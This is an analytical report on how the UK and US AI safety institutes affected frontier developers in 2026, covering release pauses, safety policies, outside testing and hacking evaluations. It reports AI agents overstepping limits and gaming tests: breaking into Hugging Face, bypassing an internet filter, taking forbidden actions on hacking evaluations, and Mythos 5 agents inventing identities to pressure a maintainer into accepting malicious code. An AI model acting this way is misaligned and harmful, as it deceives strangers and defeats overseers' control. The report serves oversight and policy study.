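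The institute published these numbers on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI may have had them earlier, because the institute usually reports privately first. If it did, they might have contributed to its decision to keep the most dangerous abilities from ordinary customers. OpenAI's own explanation, given publicly a month before the launch, was that it was applying its own policy to its own measurements, and nothing in the record contradicts it. A dated report from the institute, with OpenAI's reply, would show whether the British results influenced the decision.

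The autumn dispute over access was also a rough test of how much a launch depends on the British institute. There are no reports that Anthropic or OpenAI postponed Mythos 5.1, or the three models they launched on 22 September, so that British testers could catch up.

### Pauses that the companies imposed on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work in the second half of 2026. These decisions matter here because an institute might have prompted them, and because they show what developers do on their own.

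OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. In July a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI afterwards paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Hugging Face and OpenAI's own investigators uncovered the attack, and METR, a private evaluator, examined it in August. Neither government institute is known to have found it.

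In September OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that bypassed an internet filter during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents triggered the pause.

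OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to go on public sale in October, after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The British institute had measured the same type of fault in the original Astra, and happened to publish its figures on the day the news broke. OpenAI had received the institute's report on that model and would probably have looked harder for the fault in the next one, so the institute may have influenced the decision. The Wall Street Journal credits OpenAI's internal tests, though, and after a summer spent dealing with runaway agents, OpenAI had little need of outside prompting to look for this fault.

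Amodei announced Anthropic's decision in an essay on 30 November, and news outlets disagreed about what he had postponed. CyberScoop reported that the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The Associated Press described a delay to training, in a story WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

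The essay supports the Associated Press. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the *pretraining* of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, so this one could not have been on sale in November even without the delay. Amodei attributed the delay to concerns about the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). He wrote that no incident had prompted it.

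The six weeks apply to the training run, but the confusion is understandable because Anthropic was also holding back releases. In a different passage, which CyberScoop quoted, Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. That pause has no fixed length and ends when Anthropic judges its classifiers good enough. Amodei added that the company had limited the internal use of one model while staff tested it further.

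Critics questioned whether there was much of a pause. Tech Trenches observed that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day pretraining starts, and that products had kept shipping. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The post did find one piece of outside support, the prospectus filed on 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The delay is better documented than most claims in this dispute, because companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus and Anthropic filed this one before the November date had passed.

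It also shows that a developer can gain from announcing caution. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches warned against reading too much into the rise, because a large stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Still, the price would more likely have fallen if investors had expected the delay to be costly.

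Other measures suggest that the caution was real. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei did not credit a government institute with the training delay, and it would be surprising if one had caused it, since the institutes mostly test finished or nearly finished models. They could more plausibly have contributed to the pause on releases, because both institutes try to break misuse classifiers, and Amodei wrote that "we found" the classifiers were below standard. He did not explain how. Reports from government red teams might be part of that finding, or Anthropic's own tests might account for all of it.

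### A power to block a model

In these cases, developers held models back because of their own findings or because officials with real power, or access to it, pressured them. Some people conclude that testers need that power themselves. TNW reported that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said on X after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing.

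Anthropic has proposed a version of this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June that the government should have the power to stop unsafe models from reaching the public. The November essay goes further. Mathur reports that it would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations licensed by the government, would then test it. Regulators could block the model's sale, training or internal use if they judged the risks unacceptable. Amodei suggested that Congress could give CAISSI, the renamed American institute, the job of deciding when a pause is warranted.

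Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before such use and to let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This rule would delay a model's use inside the company but would not directly delay its release to the public, a distinction that news reports about "pausing AI" often blur.

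American legislators have been more cautious. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require every frontier developer to have an outside auditor licensed by the American institute. Transformer points out that developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about making AI trustworthy but nothing about making the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it trustworthy. He also argued that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to comply with would let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

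The Fable 5 case gives his first point some support. Officials made a model unavailable worldwide within days, after discussions that outsiders cannot examine and on a technical ground that the developer disputed in detail. European lawmakers also used the phrase "kill switch" at the time to argue that Europe should have its own AI systems. But the case supports a statute at least as much. Washington already had the power to block a model and used it without published criteria. A law could specify who decides, on what evidence, how soon, and how a company can appeal. Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" when its models came back.

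Le Pogam's second point, about incumbents, also needs an answer. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei argued that a federal law should not stop states from passing stricter ones, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. An incumbent would be expected to want the opposite on both points. None of this makes compliance cheap for a newcomer, so a sensible law would apply only to models above a high threshold of capability.

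Other critics accept Amodei's goal but doubt that his plan would achieve it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, discussed Amodei's earlier September essay, which compared outside monitors inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Karpf argued that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on banks, and that monitors without such penalties behind them are not comparable. He also doubted that the industry can restrain itself, and noted that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay his company's stock market listing. The November proposal partly meets Karpf's objection because it includes a power to block.

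Thezvi, a newsletter writer who supports mandatory audits, asked who would audit the risk reports and who would decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a company could game such a report fairly easily. Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI safety law, SB 53, and kept its own policy alongside it. He also points out that the major developers already let outsiders test their models before release, but nothing obliges them to act on the results. Giving regulators a veto would change that only if someone also decided which results trigger it.

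The hardest thing to write into law is when a release should be blocked. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has worked out what slowing the frontier would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers in a hurry will otherwise adopt a flawed version. The institutes' record supports him. A rule that blocked any model with a universal jailbreak would block every system the British testers have tried. A rule based on how many hours experts need to break the safeguards would shift with the experts' skill, and a rule based on dangerous abilities could allow models whose abilities the testers had failed to draw out. A workable rule would probably consider several things together, including what the model can do without safeguards, how hard the safeguards are to break and how quickly the developer can react.

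A veto might also make the testing worse. OpenAI and Anthropic probably gave testers such deep access in part because the testers could not use it to stop a launch. A company facing a possible ban would have more reason to hand over only what the law required, so a law mandating testing would have to specify the access in some detail.

The most common objection in Washington to delaying releases is that Chinese developers would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American releases. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and benefit from leaks. If these advantages are worth six months of progress, and American companies hold each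 new model back for six months longer, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the best models on each side may hardly change.

The argument works best for a rule that delays public release, which is what most people mean by an institute blocking a launch. It is less reassuring about limits on training or computing power. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the United States' lead, though probably not erase it, but its estimates are rough and the article lists caveats. The developer can also keep using the model internally during a release delay, and some of the 2026 incidents happened during internal use.

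The cases from 2026 line up as follows.

| Case | What happened | Who decided | Reason given | The institutes' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations | Anthropic | Leap in capability, especially hacking | British institute tested it early and published results after the announcement |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Offline worldwide from 12 June; Fable back on 1 July | US Commerce Department, after a political struggle | Bypass that Amazon reported | British findings before launch; CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, with little apparent influence on the order |
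| GPT-5.6 (June to July) | Vetted partners first, public launch later | OpenAI, at the US government's request | National security | British institute found jailbreaks; CAISI peripheral |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Staged launch with hacking abilities restricted | OpenAI | "Critical" rating under its own policy | British institute tested it before release; influence possible but undocumented |
| OpenAI's training pauses (August and September) | Some training stopped, later nearly all work on its top models | OpenAI | Agents escaping their limits | None known |
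| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI shelved the October release | OpenAI | Failure to stay within its assignments in internal tests | British institute had measured a similar fault in the previous model |
| Anthropic's next model (announced November) | Pretraining moved from November to January | Anthropic | Security of weights, alignment | None known |
| Anthropic's general releases (announced November) | On hold, no end date | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers below standard | Possible, through red-team reports; undocumented |

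## Whether outside testing and written safety policies spread because of the institutes

An institute would have a larger effect if it changed how developers handle all their models than if it got one filter repaired or one launch postponed. Narayan claimed roughly this broader effect in a December 2025 UK government press release, saying the AI Security Institute (AISI) was helping "to raise standards across the sector". After the institutes opened, more developers did let outsiders test their models, and more published a frontier safety policy. But at least one company had done each of these things before Britain had an institute.

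### Who published first

METR, a non-profit evaluator, came up with the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic piloted the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. On 27 October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged developers to publish their policies before the Bletchley summit and described nine processes that a policy could cover. The UK's AI Safety Institute opened six days later, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December.

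No institute can therefore have prompted Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's appeared a month after the British institute opened, so the institute could have influenced it. But the institute's staff had done little by then, and the government's request before the summit is a likelier influence. OpenAI may also have been following Anthropic.

In May 2024, around the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish written safety policies, test their models for severe risks and put the necessary protections in place. Three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. According to METR's 2025 update of that paper, twelve companies had a policy by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories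 did not.

The number of policies rose from three to twelve in nineteen months, and Seoul probably explains a good part of the increase, since the companies had made a public promise that journalists and campaigners could check. But governments obtained that promise at a summit, and Britain had been planning summits before it had an institute. The institute's own contribution is harder to see. In September 2024 it invited developers and researchers to a conference on designing and carrying out these policies. The AI Security Institute's list of posts shows that in February 2025 it published papers on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), which it offered as a way for developers to put their policies into action. The conference and papers gave developers opportunities to change their policies, but they don't show that any developer did.

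Since then, companies may also have published or improved their safety policies because of the law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

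### What the policies have in common

Most of these policies require stronger protections as a model's dangerous abilities grow. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Most of the policies cover a model's ability to help make biological weapons, to hack, and to automate AI research.

METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements. All twelve include measures against misuse after release, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting the model's weights from theft. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven promise to test in a way that doesn't underestimate what the model can do.

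The elements that would burden a company most are thus among the less common ones. Government testers have worked on the rarest element, thorough elicitation, since their first year. If the institutes had shaped what companies wrote, one might expect more of the policies to mention it.

Policies that share an element can also differ substantially. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. OpenAI also asks how much a model would help a novice, but it compares that help with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI's baseline is fixed, so a dangerous model counts as dangerous even if every rival sells something similar. Under Meta's wording, a company could argue that its model adds nothing unique once a competitor has released an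 equally dangerous one.

Cohere and NVIDIA focus less on catastrophes and more on risks in particular uses, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination. METR counts both among its twelve companies with "frontier safety policies", though their policies differ from Anthropic's in this respect.

### Who does the outside testing

Private evaluators were testing unreleased models before any government institute existed. METR evaluated GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers, and dates that work to March 2023, more than seven months before the British institute opened. Its next listed evaluation is of GPT-4o in August 2024, the month the American institute signed its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR has since tested the two companies' models regularly, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

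The long gap is consistent with the institutes having had some influence. Outside testing could have remained occasional if governments had not begun asking for it, and the two companies may have set up a routine for outside testers in 2024 because government testers were coming. METR's own staffing and priorities could explain the gap equally well.

Private evaluators were also advising the government. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, proposed that the Bletchley summit include demonstrations of AI risks and of how evaluations can find them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe Apollo as part of an ecosystem that emerged around the institute and the summit. The institute may well have helped it grow, but Apollo was urging officials to take up testing before the institute opened.

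The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers roughly shows how far outside testing had spread by late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described outside tests in published documents about their models. xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported some in answers to a survey. The comparison found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

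Seven of the nine testers that OpenAI named for GPT-5 were not government bodies. METR tested whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself or sabotage its users' work. Apollo looked for deception, SecureBio for biological risks and Pattern Labs for hacking ability, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to jailbreak it. The seventh, Microsoft's red team, was hardly an outsider, since Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Anthropic's named testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the British institute and Apollo. Without the two government institutes, each company's list would still include outside testers.

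Developers also mean different things by outside testing. Google's outside testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated how severe the results were and wrote the reports. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after its own employees were already using the model widely. Testing on that schedule can protect customers, but it comes too late to protect the company's internal systems, where some of the incidents of 2026 took place. xAI and Z.ai said their outside tests finished before broad internal use, but the only evidence for this is the companies' own statements.

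Private evaluators also examine how companies assess their own risks. METR was already doing this in October 2025, and in 2026 it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. In July the British institute described its attacks on the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their AI agents. METR had described a similar exercise on Anthropic's systems in March.

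### Inspect

The British institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, its free software for testing language models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results, and Inspect runs the test. It can give the model tools, hold conversations of many turns and have a second model grade the answers. Testers don't have to write this software themselves, and two teams that run the same test in Inspect can compare their results more easily.

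The institute released Inspect in April 2024. According to techUK's *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, the institute regarded open-source software as a way to coordinate the many groups working on AI safety. That November it added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. It has since released tools for running AI agents inside sealed test environments and for analysing the long transcripts that agents produce. In June 2026 it published its Engineering Playbook, which contains parts of the software it uses for its own evaluations.

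Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, non-profits, assurance firms and AI companies. They do not list any AI companies among its current users.

Inspect, the institute's software, is good evidence that the institute changed how other testers work, but weaker evidence that it changed what developers do. It may have affected developers indirectly, because a private evaluator might have used it to find a problem that a company then fixed. The private evaluator would normally get the credit for such a fix. Without Inspect, though, evaluators would presumably have used other tools or written their own.

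### The October 2026 paper

On 12 October 2026, AISI set out what it wants developers to do differently in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Narayan confirmed the same day that his scientists were again testing the latest models. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, the prime minister had committed Britain to working towards standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems.

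The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks, and that dangers now appear earlier, while models are still in development. This is a considerable change of focus for an institute that became known for testing models shortly before release. Pre-release tests would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, because the attack happened during an internal evaluation.

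The paper identifies the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent, drawing on three years of testing and on work with industry and with CAISI, its American counterpart. The institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hopes to develop the practices with developers, who would adopt them voluntarily. The agreed practices could later inform formal technical standards, which could matter a good deal because customers, insurers and regulators can ask a company whether it meets a published standard. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, covers monitoring what AI systems do. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

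The paper is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on developers, and measuring it later will be difficult. Four days after it appeared, American agencies including CAISI published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They include hiring independent external auditors and starting a training run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment. In July, the institutes' international network had also completed its first guidance on evaluating AI systems, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a developer tightens its controls in 2027, it might be following any of these documents or reacting to its own accidents.

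### Developers with and without agreements

If the institutes spread these practices, developers that worked with them early should have gone further than developers that signed late or not at all. The table compares eight developers, using METR's December 2025 comparison for the policies and the Future of Life Institute's for outside testing.

| Developer | Agreement with the American institute | Elements in its policy, out of nine | Outside testing reported for its 2025 model |
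|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | 9 | British institute and Apollo Research |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | 9 | Nine named testers |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | 9 | Unnamed testers |
| xAI | May 2026 | 6 | Unnamed testers, in a survey answer |
| Meta | None by May 2026 | 9 | None mentioned |
| Z.ai | None known | No policy in the comparison | A Chinese state research academy |
| DeepSeek | None known | No policy in the comparison | None mentioned |
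| Alibaba | None known | No policy in the comparison | None mentioned |

The completeness of a company's written policy is only weakly related to whether the company has an agreement with an institute. Meta's policy has all nine of the elements METR looked for, as do Anthropic's and OpenAI's. So do the policies of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Microsoft, whose policy was in place before it signed with the American institute or announced its partnership with the British one in May 2026. A company can evidently write a complete policy without working with an institute. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a policy with all nine isn't necessarily strong.

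Outside testing fits the agreements better than written safety policies do. The two companies with the oldest American agreements named the most testers. But part of this match is circular, because the institutes are among the named testers, so any company that works with them has some outside testing to report. Counting only private testers is fairer, and OpenAI is still well ahead on that count.

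Even this difference can't show that the agreements caused anything. Anthropic and OpenAI were working with METR in March 2023, so they already favoured outside testing when the institutes were founded. The same problem affected Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments. Chinese developers differ from American ones in too many other ways to serve as a comparison group. Z.ai's tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to a government ministry, which suggests that a developer can have state testing without British or American help.

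Another problem is that "none mentioned" in the table does not necessarily mean there was no testing. In August 2026, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* listed Meta among the developers that the British institute works with. Meta may have started cooperating after Llama 4, or it may have allowed some testing earlier without mentioning it.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

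Anthropic, which published the first frontier safety policy, later weakened it. In December 2025 METR counted Anthropic among the eight developers whose policies gave conditions for halting development. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* lists a later revision, version 3.1.

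This weakens the case that written policies are a settled norm. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic allowed itself to continue in that situation. By the time it did so, the British institute had been working with the company for well over a year and Anthropic had publicly thanked both institutes for their help, but neither had any power to hold it to its promise.

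The effect on Anthropic's conduct is less clear. The new version requires regular risk reports, and METR's review of one gave outsiders something more specific to criticise than a promise. In November, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training and held back releases. Adopting or dropping a written commitment is weak evidence of how a company will behave.

### Whether the institutes led or followed

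The dates favour the view that the institutes took up practices others had started. METR proposed the policies and Anthropic wrote the first, and METR was testing models before either government had a team to do so. Supporters of the institutes can reply that the institutes may still have made these practices normal. One evaluator working with two willing companies in early 2023 did not make outside testing an industry norm, and nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison appeared after the Seoul summit.

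That reply is a stronger defence of governments than of institutes. Ministers asked for the policies, summits produced the commitments, and California legislators made publishing a policy a legal duty. Australia announced a similar plan on 10 November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier companies that want to operate there would have to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Officials who draft such laws need help from people who understand testing, so an institute can influence developers by advising those officials, although this would leave little public evidence.

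The institutes can most plausibly take credit for the expectation that a developer will let a *government* test its model before release. This began as a promise to Sunak in June 2023, before the British institute opened, but its staff turned it into regular practice at several companies. British MPs do not think the expectation is strong enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the need for independent verification of companies' safety claims.

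American policy may be moving towards private auditors instead. In autumn 2026 leading developers promised the White House that an external auditor would check their internal safety controls. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, companies may choose their own auditors, who need no government licence, and the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks its promise because the promise is public. Under this arrangement, outside checks could become routine at the largest American developers without either institute taking part.

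## Whether governments gained expertise they could use

An institute could be worth funding even if it never changed how developers behave, because without one, ministers would learn what AI models can do mainly from the companies that sell them. But a government gains usable expertise only if its testers measure models well, if they learn things the companies did not tell them, and if someone with authority acts on what they learn. The British institute has published enough for readers to judge each condition separately, while the American one has published much less.

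### The simulated attack on a company network

The best-documented measurements concern hacking. A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. The Last Ones, a test from the British institute, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network, explores it and tries to move from machine to machine until it controls everything.

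In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, though other accounts report only one success.

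Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model with a true success rate of 30% would have about a 38% chance of finishing two or fewer times in ten attempts. The scores on single-skill challenges are also close. On the hardest of these, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but the institute had reported 73% for Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier, possibly on a slightly different set of tasks. Both models did perform much better in the tests than those released a few months before.

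The simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no defenders, lacks the defensive software that companies often run, and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it was inside the network. The test may also understate the danger, because the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and a well-funded attacker could pay for more. The model was still improving with larger budgets up to that limit.

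Mythos Preview failed a different simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that a later version finished The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten, but TokenFeed is a news aggregator and therefore a weak source.

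### Tests that the models outgrow

The institute also estimates how quickly AI models' hacking ability is growing. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute deserves credit for publishing the revisions, but a minister who had planned around the November estimate would have had too little time to prepare.

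It spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer systems, reviewed the design. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research and is much better protected than the one in The Last Ones, including by software that looks for intruders. The designers did not plant a route to the target, so the model had to find its own.

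| Simulation | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed attempts; a fault in the equipment ended a twelfth |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 worth of tokens to complete the test, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

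Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking. The network had no security staff watching it, no cloud services and no real users, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The institute had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without passwords. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the institute's own review missed the error.

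Cheating also complicates the measurements. The institute counts a model as cheating when it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach its goal. In July 2026 the institute reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time on its hacking evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Testers who check only whether the model reached its goal could mistake cheating for skill, so somebody has to read the transcripts. The institute's free software for analysing them is a good sign of competence.

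The institute measures hacking ability well enough to show large jumps and is open about what its tests leave out, but it is much worse at predicting when the next jump will come.

### Specialists on public pay

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the taskforce that became the UK's AI Security Institute, the government's technology department had one AI researcher. Within a year he had more than 30 technical staff, he wrote in the institute's May 2024 progress report, and the institute now has more than 100. It hired research leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, including Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and the professors Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal.

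The institute can't match AI companies' salaries, so it has to attract people in other ways. Its researchers can attack several rival companies' unreleased models with the filters switched off, which few other employers could offer. It also opened an office in San Francisco, close to the companies it recruits from. It pays outsiders for skills it lacks, as it did through a bounty scheme for new tests in 2024 and a £27 million programme of alignment research grants.

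This record shows that a government can recruit specialists quickly. It is weaker evidence that a government can keep them, because headcount can grow even when many people leave. Leadership has changed often. Ilott was director in November 2024, Adam Beaumont was director by December 2025, and de Zoete was in charge by autumn 2026.

The American institute has had a different problem with recruitment. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. Transformer reported that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Other researchers at AI companies may hesitate to take a job they could lose because of where they used to work.

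### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 the British institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents in a hacking evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet since 25 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run the evaluation 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

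In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused to accept the code. Agents also sent deceptive messages to other people, and one left instructions online that later agents found and used. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects.

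Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These proportions don't show how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs influenced one another, and some prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

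The institute presented the episode partly as a success, calling it "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". This claim has some merit. Its staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, then read all 122 runs and published a detailed account a week after the discovery. They also established that a leading model would deceive strangers to finish a task without being told to, which the institute had never seen before in the real world.

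But the test was meant to compare two simulated networks, not to find out whether agents would deceive the public. The institute had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour three days after it began. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved, and that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals had prevented harm.

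The institute also had recent warnings. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two weeks earlier, and the institute had published its own findings on cheating on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action. Any tester who knew that models regularly broke the rules of hacking exercises had good reason to restrict the models' internet access.

The developers were no more careful than the institute. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during hacking tests. An outside partner had connected Anthropic's models by mistake, whereas the institute opened the connection on purpose. The institute's decision was a worse error of judgement, and it matters more for a public body that expects companies to take its safety advice.

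The institute's investigators showed expertise after the alarm, but its evaluators had set up a dangerous experiment without adequate protections. A government has to take some risks to learn what the most dangerous models can do, but this test did not need unrestricted internet access.

The institute promised to limit internet access to cases where staff can justify it, to monitor agents while they work, and to check that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also began auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and said it planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the remaining work, according to UK AISI's list of posts.

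The Zero Energy tests are evidence that the institute kept at least some of these promises. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that the institute ran the tests with the internet off. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported that it also separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the test. The router error shows that the institute was still making mistakes in setting up its tests, but this time the models had no way to reach outsiders.

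### What the institute found and the developers did not publish

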